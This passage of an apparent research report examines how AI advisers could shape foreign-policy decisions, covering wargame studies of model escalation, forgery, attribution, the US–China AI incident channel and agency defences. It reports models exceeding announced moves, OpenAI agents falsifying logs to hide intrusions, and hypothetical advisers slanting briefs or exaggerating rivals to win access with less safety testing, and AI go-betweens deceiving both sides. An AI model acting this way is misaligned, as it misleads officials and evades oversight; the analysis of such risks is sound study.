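A comparison with national-security experts instead of students gave a less reassuring result. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and experts the same US–China crisis scenario. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the study dates from 2024 and used older models.

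### Negotiating in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests whether a model can persuade others, which is hard to judge from its choices on a menu of crisis responses. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Their promises aren't binding, so a good player has to make alliances and judge when to break them.

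In 2022, Meta's system Cicero reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy by combining a language model with strategic planning software. Rivera and colleagues point out that its core planning ability came from that software and not from the language model alone. Cicero therefore shows that a machine can negotiate well enough to compete with people, but not that an ordinary chatbot can. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), by Duffy and colleagues, introduced a test harness that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiations, so researchers can test the kind of model an official might use.

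Payne's simulated crises offer more direct evidence on whether ordinary models mislead, because each model announced a move before choosing one. In low-level moves, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once its moves became nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 70% of mid-level moves and 60% of high-level ones. Its opponents could see its record but did not adapt.

The most dramatic surprise came in a game where GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 had described its plan as "strictly limited", but an accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

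The models were much worse at getting their way through threats. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. The opponents were also models, though, and a frightened human leader might respond differently.

Success at the game Diplomacy also does not show that a model would be a good or a dangerous diplomat. Players expect betrayal, and the board and rules stay fixed. Real diplomats may deal with the same people for decades, and Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that they can negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules.

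### From the menu to the minister's desk

Pozniak and Sania searched the titles and abstracts of 79,954 publications, up to April 2026, for tests of AI in foreign policy. They found 12, seven of which used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. Their list omits the 2025 benchmark and Payne's study, so the count is too low, but adding these would not change the overall result much.

They argue that multiple-choice answers can mislead people who treat them as a measure of a model's overall judgement, because foreign policy has no fixed list of possible actions and no agreed measure of success. They do not test how far such answers differ from a model's written advice.

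In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, GLM and Gemini chose not to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, which makes them look hostile to it. But the only options were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", and they might have chosen a conditional agreement if one had been offered. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models tested chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 times they proposed to cooperate under certain conditions.

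In 28 of the 40 cases where a model rejected the listed options and proposed its own, at least one of two experts judged the proposal closest to the option the model had usually chosen before. Of the other 12 proposals, eight were more restrained or cooperative than the model's usual choice and four were more forceful.

A more serious problem is how much one model's behaviour varies between tests. Three of the studies report how often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons:

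| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, a single question with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, crises without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, crises with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, a final move where launching always wins | 93–100% of runs |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when it answers a single question. The table also doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is cautious or aggressive, because its choices depend on how the task is presented, and an official's question may resemble none of these tests. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. An official who asked directly might get a refusal from a model that launched nuclear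 weapons in the game.

Jensen and colleagues defend having models choose from a menu on the grounds that military planners give decision-makers several courses of action to compare. In that process, though, an AI adviser would probably write the menu and the official would choose from it. Pozniak and Sania suggest narrower tests of this kind, such as checking whether a model's list of options includes any that do not escalate. Such a test might catch an adviser that offered a commander a choice of one, two or three brigades but never suggested contacting the other side.

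Researchers could also test directly whether the actions a model picks from a menu predict the advice it gives. They would present the model with the same crisis twice, once with a menu of actions and once with a request for a one-page briefing. Experts who had not seen the model's menu choice would then judge which action the briefing favoured. Governments may already run tests like this in secret, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge.

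### Current models and older ones

The 2024 wargame and the 2025 benchmark tested models that their developers have since replaced, and a company's newer models may lean differently. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the most escalatory models in 2025. In the 2026 benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58% of answers, more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the less escalatory models in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in 2026. However, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games.

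Across successive generations, models have continued to differ from one another, and their advice has continued to vary with the country and the instructions. Models from late 2025 and early 2026 readily make nuclear threats in some simulations but rarely choose to use nuclear weapons when they answer a single question. None of the 2026 studies included officials, so it is unknown whether the models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise.

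Even these studies did not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Of the three families of models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, Gemini and ChatGPT appear in all the 2026 studies, but Grok appears only in the comparison with students. None of the studies tested the portal's own versions of these models. The instructions and documents given to those versions could shift their advice as much as the added sentences did in these experiments.

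## How would AI influence change relations between rival states?

When an AI adviser makes one government slightly more aggressive, rival governments have to respond, perhaps with AI advisers of their own. A government that arms itself out of unfounded fear can then give its rivals good reason to fear it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios are still lacking for how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. One possible scenario comes from the false AI-assisted intelligence that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Much of the other relevant evidence comes from older crises, in which people or far simpler computers made the mistakes.

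### How one missing report could start an arms race

Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint and arming. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to the state that is choosing.

| | The rival is restrained | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Arming | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game because each state would choose restraint if it were sure the other would too. If p is the probability that the rival is restrained, restraint is worth 4p on average. Arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is the better choice only if p is more than two-thirds.

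A government that sees a 75% chance of its rival staying restrained will stay restrained too, since restraint is then worth 3 and arming 2.75. If an AI adviser lowers the government's estimate to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so the government arms. Very little slanting is needed to cause this change. The drop halves the odds from 3:1 to 1.5:1, which is the effect of leaving one report out of the morning brief if that report was twice as likely to appear when the rival was restrained as when it was not.

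The rival will probably notice and arm too, leaving each state with 2 instead of 4. Anyone who later checks the adviser's forecast will see that the rival armed, so the mistake will look like good judgement.

Suspicion of an adviser can have the same effect. Suppose a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival's AI adviser will persuade the rival to arm. The state then puts the chance of the rival's restraint at no more than 60%, so it arms, even if the adviser is sound.

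The Soviet Union had a crude version of such an adviser. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said officers sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. The KGB also used a computer model that rated Soviet power against American power, set at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at about 60, and in 1984 the model's rating was 45, according to a secret review for the US president that the US government released in 2015. No war followed, and historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

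The example depends on the government starting close to the threshold for arming. A government that was 95% sure of its rival's restraint would have to miss four such reports before it armed. The example also depends on the payoffs. If arming against a restrained rival were worth 5 instead of 3, arming would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the adviser's estimate would make no difference. An accurate adviser could also correct a government that was too suspicious, and keep it from arming.

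Governments also get evidence about each other without an AI system, such as what their officers learn when they meet. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US navies met in November to review how well they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. But each officer's account of the meeting may still reach the minister as a summary written by an AI system.

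### A threat from the wrong minister

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called Pakistan's president and threatened war. The newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The caller was an impostor, and India said Mukherjee had made no such call.

The impostor managed this without AI. The threat matched what the president's staff feared that day, though in a quiet week they might have found it absurd. A cloned voice would make such a call harder to recognise as a hoax, and an AI system could make similar calls to the defence minister and the head of the air force, whose accounts would then seem to confirm each other.

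Forged statements can also distort a crisis. In May 2017 hackers put false quotations attributed to the emir of Qatar, including friendly remarks about Iran, on the website of Qatar's state news agency. Qatar said within hours that the quotations were fake, but the denial did not help it much. Media in neighbouring countries kept reporting them, and less than two weeks later Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar. The four countries had older grievances, so the forgery may have been more of a pretext than a cause.

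Forgeries could also make it easier to dismiss true messages. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians kept more support after a scandal when they falsely called a written report misinformation, though this mostly failed when there was a video. A government that receives an unwelcome warning from a rival could similarly call it a deepfake, or sincerely believe it is one.

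Software that detects fake calls would be of limited help, because most calls between governments are genuine. Suppose a ministry gets 1,000 calls from foreign officials, ten of which are fake, and its detector correctly identifies 90% of the fake calls and 90% of the genuine ones. It will flag nine fake calls and 99 genuine ones. More than 90% of the flagged calls are therefore genuine, and one of them could be a true warning.

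The best reason to doubt that a forgery could start a nuclear war is that nuclear states do not rely on a single message. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded data from a training exercise. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. A forged order or phone call would have to pass similar checks.

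Governments can also prepare the public for fakes. In March 2022 hackers spread a fake video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Ukraine had warned about two weeks earlier that Russia might do this, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying it. The fake was also poor, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen with a good one.

Forgery therefore seems most dangerous at lower levels of a crisis, where an official can put aircraft on alert or turn back a ship before anyone has checked whether a message is real. The other side can see those actions and may react without knowing about the forgery.

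### The same model in several capitals

Two governments may get advice from the same model without telling each other. Pozniak and Sania warn that several ministries or allies could fail in the same way at once if they share suppliers and model families. They add that secrecy about classified systems makes it hard to know how far states rely on the same few models, and that a government may struggle to leave a supplier once it has built its data systems around that supplier's products.

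If allies rely on the same AI model, the main thing they lose is an independent second opinion. Suppose three allies watch the same military exercise, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for preparation for an attack. If they judge independently, the chance that at least two make the mistake is only 2.8%, so a majority vote is much more reliable than any one ally's judgement. If all three repeat the judgement of one model that errs 10% of the time, the chance that the majority is wrong rises to 10%.

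Rival states can benefit from sharing an adviser. Suppose each state in the assurance game follows an adviser that recommends restraint 70% of the time. If the two advisers decide independently, both states are restrained 49% of the time, both arm 9% of the time, and one is restrained while the other arms the remaining 42%. If both states get the same recommendation, they are both restrained 70% of the time and both arm the other 30%. The advice is no better, but the average payoff to each state rises from 2.77 to 3.4 because neither is ever restrained while the other arms. However, sharing an adviser also makes an arms race more than three times as likely.

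Whether rivals sharing a model helps therefore depends on what the model tends to recommend. It could keep two nervous rivals calm if it nearly always recommended restraint, but if it leaned towards force it would push them both towards a confrontation, as in the wargame where eight copies of one model got into arms races with each other.

The calculation assumes that the model gives both governments the same advice, but a model's advice can depend on which country asks and in which language. Two rivals that use the same model could therefore get advice that consistently favours one of them.

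Rivals may avoid each other's models. The United States and China are the least likely to share one, since each suspects the other's companies. Smaller rivals have fewer models to choose from, so they may be more likely to share one. Campaigns from Iran and Israel have already used modified versions of freely available Chinese models.

A government that knows which model its rival uses can also test its own copy of that model. It could check how the model would interpret a naval exercise, then adjust the exercise until the answer was reassuring, or look for the exercise that would cause the most panic. Soviet theorists of reflexive control wanted to exploit the way an opponent interpreted information in a similar way, but they had no copy of the opponent to practise on.

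### Whose agent was it?

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attack to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had helped them. If the United States had retaliated against Iraq in the first few days, it would have punished the wrong country.

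AI agents make states more likely to misjudge who is responsible for an intrusion, because an agent may do something nobody intended. Suppose an agent built on a Chinese model gets into the control system of an American port. China may have sent it, a Chinese company may have lost control of it during a test, or it may have gone beyond a harmless instruction. Someone in a third country may also have downloaded the model and used it to build the agent. Identifying the model would do little to show which of these happened.

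Concealment is also weaker evidence of human intent than it used to be. Investigators have usually taken it as a sign that a person wanted to avoid blame. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity. A state could therefore mistake an accident at a company for something people deliberately covered up.

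Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, says that if an AI agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Evidence that is harder for a guilty state to provide would be more useful than a denial, which guilty and innocent governments would both issue. Suppose an American official thinks the port incident is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. If China would hand over the company's logs 60% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time after an attack, receiving the logs should raise the official's estimate of the chance of an accident to 86%. A refusal should lower it to 31%. But China might refuse even after an accident, because the logs would reveal how its best model works, and it would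 then look guilty.

Attribution is difficult but possible. Intelligence agencies can look for orders, payments and conversations as well as code, and an attack is usually easier to explain when it fits a wider plan. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korea. Researchers soon showed that some of these traces were forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. However, the charges came more than two years after the attack, and a crisis may last only a few days.

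Uncertainty about who is responsible can also help keep the peace. A government that does not want to retaliate can accept the other side's claim that an AI agent malfunctioned, even if it has doubts. This works until a state learns that it can attack repeatedly and blame a company each time.

### An AI system between two governments

Most of these dangers come from AI systems that advise one side. Two governments could also share a system that carries messages between them, translates them and drafts compromises.

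The Camp David talks of 1978 show why AI might help rival states negotiate. American mediators wrote a single draft for both Egypt and Israel, asked each side what was wrong with it, and revised it more than 20 times in 13 days. An AI system could produce a revision within seconds, check it against every earlier concession, and compare the versions in each language for phrases that the two sides might later read differently.

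Some experimental evidence suggests that people like the drafts an AI mediator writes. In a 2024 study in *Science* by Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups of British people gave their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI system wrote a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the participants had little to lose, and the human mediators were not professional diplomats.

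An AI go-between could also keep each side's secrets. Suppose two countries are negotiating over a demilitarised strip along their border. One would accept a width of up to 30 kilometres and the other needs at least 20, but neither wants to reveal its limit. If both gave their limits to the AI in confidence, it could report that an agreement was possible and propose 25 kilometres.

This power also makes the go-between dangerous. If it favoured one side, it could propose 29 or 21. Either figure is within both countries' limits, so both might agree, and only the go-between would know who had got the worse deal. A system that its developer had rewarded for reaching agreements might serve neither government, and tell each that the other was about to leave the talks. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the rival states' own AI systems go further and secretly make a deal with each other.

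Human go-betweens have distorted messages without meaning to. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American journalist, John Scali, and a KGB officer, Alexander Feklisov, met for lunch and discussed terms for ending it. The White House took these as an offer from Moscow, but Feklisov apparently had no authority to make one, and each man later said that the other had proposed the terms. An overly helpful AI system could similarly present a diplomat's vague remark as an offer.

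The main objection is that better drafting does not solve the hardest problems. States have reasons to lie about what they would accept, as Pozniak and Sania point out. If the first country claimed that it could accept at most 24 kilometres and the second that it needed at least 26, the go-between would wrongly conclude that no agreement was possible. The countries would also have to trust each other to keep the agreement, and an AI system cannot make an army withdraw. Its most likely use is therefore a fairly modest one, in technical talks where both sides already want a deal.

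### Believing that the rival is catching up

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The air force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the most alarming figures. By September 1961 the agencies had used better satellite pictures to reduce the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

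An AI adviser could create a similar gap in AI itself. Suppose a government requires three months of safety tests before its agencies can use a new model, and believes it is six months ahead of its rival. It expects to finish the tests and still be ahead. If the adviser reports that the lead is only two months, officials may decide to shorten the tests. The adviser, or its successor, would then get wider access after less scrutiny without having argued against the tests.

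The adviser may exaggerate how close an AI race is without having this aim, because it was trained on thousands of articles about the race. As with the air force, though, it would make sense to be more suspicious of an estimate when its source benefits from it.

Governments' beliefs about who is ahead in AI seem to affect what they will consider. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that President Trump's confidence in America's lead makes it easier for him to approve AI talks with China. By the same reasoning, an AI adviser that convinced him the lead had disappeared could make him less willing to talk. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

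Officials already argue this way without an AI system's help. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Companies have made similar arguments when they wanted lighter regulation. An AI adviser would add to a debate that already has many interested parties.

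A government can also check some of its adviser's claims about a rival. It can test the rival's public models, estimate how many chips the rival has bought and compare the adviser's figures with those of outside experts. Secret military systems are much harder to judge, so an adviser would have more room to exaggerate about them. Alarm could backfire on a scheming adviser, because a government that thinks it is losing may tighten security around its own models or decide that an agreement is now worth having.

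### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these problems. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

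ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would take place in November. They described the channel in almost the same words, except that the White House referred to "SI incidents" and the State Council to "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it.

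Neither text defined what counts as an incident, which matters more than the name. The White House announcement also gave no date for the channel to open, and left unclear what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country would be a likely trigger. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts for officials, but would exclude a case like the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, which Triolo's would cover.

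Triolo also says that both governments first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home. Australia learned about the June incident only when OpenAI informed it in September. Two presidents cannot use a hotline to warn each other about an incident that a company has not yet discovered or has kept to itself.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that each side would be able to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models, and that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

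Who is assigned to receive AI alerts could matter a great deal. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated in an alert for the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. An AI alert would be just as useless to an air-defence officer if it reached only a trade official.

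Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. China's account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding Bessent described.

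The idea has a precedent from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Washington has not explained what would count as enough human involvement. A commander might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

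Even a strict version would do little to limit influence through advice, since an AI's advice may still steer a general who approves every strike. Liao similarly warns that, without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first AI dialogue and that the next was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. The two men's teams also handle trade, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could easily affect the AI talks. Washington tightened its controls on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own.

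The US and Chinese militaries are holding their own talks on crisis communication, which they discussed in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But in early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

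China has shut down such a channel before, suspending a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says they made only limited use of it afterwards. A crisis over Taiwan is also when an unexplained AI agent in a port or power grid would be most likely to look like the start of an attack.

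## What can governments and developers do about it?

A hotline between governments helps only after something has gone wrong. Other defences could stop a slanted brief or a forged call before it affects a decision, but each protects against only some of the ways AI systems could influence governments.

| Defence | Route it protects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Records and damage reviews | Internal documents | A proposal |
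| Analytic standards and disclosure | Internal documents | Long use, little testing against AI |
| Writing down a view before seeing the AI's | Internal documents, open conversation | Suggestive results from one trial |
| Comparing several models | Internal documents, open conversation | Experiments that show how it can fail |
| Calling back on a known number | Covert channels | Individual cases |
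| Sharing threat reports | Covert channels | Individual cases |
| Developers' risk thresholds | Mainly open conversation and covert channels | Rules in place, effect unknown |

### Finding out what an AI system touched

If an agency discovers that an AI agent has been slanting its briefs for six months, the supplier can fix the model. But Graves points out that the supplier cannot recall an intelligence estimate or work out which decisions relied on it. She proposes that agencies appoint AI counterintelligence officers to do this. These officers would work for the agency, not the supplier, and would have a security clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to understand what model auditors find.

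The officer would track which datasets each agent used and which assessments it helped shape. The officer would also check whether an agent behaves differently in high-stakes work than in routine work. Graves expects most anomalies to have innocent explanations.

Agencies vet their staff again every few years, and Graves wants them to do the same with models. A new examination would take account of changes in the model's training, newly discovered faults and the work the agency now uses it for.

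If a model proved unreliable, the officer would lead a damage review and reopen the affected judgements. Good records would make this much faster. Suppose an agency issues 200 AI-assisted assessments a week and finds a fault after six months. It has 5,200 assessments to review, which would take one person about two and a half years at an hour each. If the records show that only one in 20 used the faulty version on the affected subject, the same person could finish in under seven weeks.

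Even a thorough review would not undo all the damage. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people keep relying on information after learning it was false, so an official who has spent six months believing a neighbouring state is hostile may still believe it after the agency withdraws the assessments.

Graves reports no trial of her proposal. The records help only once somebody suspects a problem, and a model with the same bias in all its work would show no difference between routine and high-stakes tasks. An agency might reasonably prefer to give these duties to an existing office. Graves replies that existing offices check for other things, such as whether a system performs as specified or whether someone has broken into it.

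### Rules for the finished document

American intelligence agencies already have rules that make some kinds of steering harder. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. It also assigns ranges to probability words, such as 20–45% for "unlikely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely". An AI system drafting an assessment that puts the chance of an attack at 30% should therefore write "unlikely", and a reviewer can object if it writes "we cannot rule out an attack" instead.

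Agencies could easily strengthen this rule by printing the numerical range beside each term. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar vocabulary from the UN's climate reports and found that readers understood the words more consistently when the ranges appeared beside them.

The directive also says that analysis should draw on all available sources, but a reader with only the finished document cannot check whether it did. The directive dates from 2015, before AI agents, and does not address who or what selected the evidence.

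The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026 for policymaking in general, fill part of that gap. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under the transparency principle, officials should disclose where and how they used a language model, and give more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it corrected the grammar. For example, Fourie and colleagues disclose that a model helped them gather material and drafted their summary table.

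A disclosure would have to be specific to be useful. An official would learn very little from "prepared with AI assistance", but one who read "an AI system chose these seven reports from ten" might ask about the other three.

Rigour means checking the model's output against original sources, which would not reveal a report the model left out. The fairness principle comes closer to dealing with omissions, because under it officials should identify what the model has under-represented and look for it elsewhere. Accountability means a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. That should make people more careful, but someone could also be blamed for a choice they had no practical way of checking.

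To stay in control, an agency needs to keep its ability to do the work without the model. For one brief in 20, analysts could also write their own version directly from the raw reports and compare it with the AI system's. If the median times in the Anthropic trial held (90 minutes without an agent and 65 with one), the extra briefs would add about 7% to the analysts' workload. The comparison would also reveal any slants in the AI system's briefs that the analysts don't share.

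Fourie and colleagues do not test whether the principles change what officials do.

### Writing down a view first

The Anthropic trial did not show whether stating a view first protects analysts or whether the analysts who did so already knew more. An agency could find out by requiring a randomly chosen half of its analysts to state their views first.

A note that takes ten minutes to write would use up 40% of the 25 minutes that an agent seemed to save in the trial. The note would be more useful if it also listed the evidence the analyst expected to see. An analyst who has written "check whether these units exercised here last autumn" is more likely to notice if the brief does not mention it.

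The analyst should probably not show the agent this note. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents assigned opposing beliefs analysed the same data. They reported different and often opposite conclusions, because they tried several analyses and tended to select one that fitted their assigned belief. An agent told what its user expects might do the same.

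Telling the agent which method to use seems safer. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines a medical task in which the agent had to decide whether to adjust for follow-up visits and medication. If a treatment makes people ill, and ill people see the doctor more often, comparing only people with the same number of visits hides some of the harm. The researchers gave the model GLM-5.2 clearer instructions about what they wanted to measure and which events came after the treatment. They suggest that such instructions can reduce the influence of how a user frames a question, though they tested this on only one model and one design.

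### Asking a second model

An agency could give the same raw reports to models from two companies and have a person examine where their outputs differ. This helps only to the extent that the models have different biases.

A second model used to check a first model's answer should not see that answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could inspect the evidence for themselves. A single plainly worded cue overturned many of their correct verdicts, with every model and on all five datasets. More capable judges were no more resistant, and the commercial models changed more verdicts when they investigated more. A second model that starts from the first one's conclusion may therefore do little more than endorse it.

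Comparing numbers alone can also miss a slant. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers added a statement of belief to the instructions for agents doing a statistical analysis. The agents' estimates barely changed, but one agent's written conclusions almost always supported the stated belief. The agents differed in which modelling decisions they changed in response, so a list of warning signs for one model might not work for another.

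Running the models costs little compared with the staff time needed to resolve their disagreements. Many disagreements will be harmless, since even one model often answers the same question differently when asked again. An agency would have to run each model several times to distinguish a consistent bias from ordinary variation.

### Measuring deference with a coin

An agency could measure how much its own analysts defer to an AI agent by repeating the Anthropic trial with intelligence material. It would choose old cases that involved a decision with two defensible options, such as whether to treat two informants as independent, and again flip a coin to decide which option the agent favours.

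If analysts choose the favoured option a share *f* of the time, the agent's net influence is 2*f* − 1. Net influence is zero when *f* is 50%, 72% at the trial's figure of 86%, and 100% if the analysts always follow the agent. Two groups of about 60 analysts each, with every analyst making four choices, would usually be enough to detect a fall in *f* from 86% to 76% after training. The groups would need to be somewhat larger if each analyst's choices were correlated.

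Variations could test agents that give no reasons for their preferences or that leave out a relevant report.

An analyst could score zero by ignoring the agent completely, but would then lose all the benefit of using it. The exercise should therefore include questions with known answers. Suppose the agent is right in 90 cases out of 100, and each case has two possible answers. A trusting analyst accepts the agent's answer 95% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A wary analyst accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The trusting analyst gets about 88 cases right and the wary one only 80, but the trusting analyst misses eight of the agent's ten mistakes and the wary one misses two. The trusting analyst is better for routine work, and the wary one is better if an enemy may have planted the mistakes.

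Airports use a similar method. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many of the weapons they catch. An intelligence agency should probably keep the slants it plants out of live briefs, where they could reach a minister, and tell analysts afterwards what it did. It should also protect the results, because they would show a foreign intelligence service which desk defers most.

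Analysts may be more careful in an exercise than on an ordinary Tuesday, so the measured influence could be too low.

### Checking who is calling

A cloned voice is much less useful to an impostor if the official hangs up and calls back on a number from the ministry's own directory, rather than one given in the suspicious message. Condoleezza Rice describes a similar check in her memoirs. When she was US secretary of state in 2008, she kept trying to reach the real Pranab Mukherjee after the hoax call that threatened Pakistan with war. He eventually told her that he was in his constituency, where he was unlikely to be if a war were about to start.

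Other people on the same call cannot reliably confirm who a caller is, because they may be fake too. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which the finance chief and the other colleagues were all fakes. When there is no time to call back, a question about something private can expose an impostor. That summer, a Ferrari executive who doubted that a caller was his chief executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

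These cases show that the checks can work, but not how often they do. Calling back takes a few minutes and may be embarrassing, but officials can reduce both problems by agreeing on phone numbers and duty officers before a crisis. The same rule works for documents, so a school that receives an odd instruction can call the education office.

But the check verifies only identity. It would not expose a real minister who is lying, or an impostor who has taken over the minister's phone. It would also have failed against the Social Research Center in the Dark Clark operation, because its real researchers would have answered the phone and confirmed that they worked there.

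Threat reports can help with such fronts, because each company sees a different part of an operation. In the case of the International Burke Institute, OpenAI saw the requests to ChatGPT and Meta saw the attempts to place fabricated papers. A government could add information about payments and travel.

However, someone in government has to receive the reports. In 2025 the United States disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. Critics said such offices had led companies to suppress Americans' lawful speech. Sharing reports also exposes private conversations, and publishing them shows operators how investigators caught them. Neither reveals much about operators who run a model on their own computers.

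### What developers have promised

Developers publish frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. A model would reach the "critical" level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

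The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI said the framework covers only harms that meet a specific definition of severe, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It said it would address them through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

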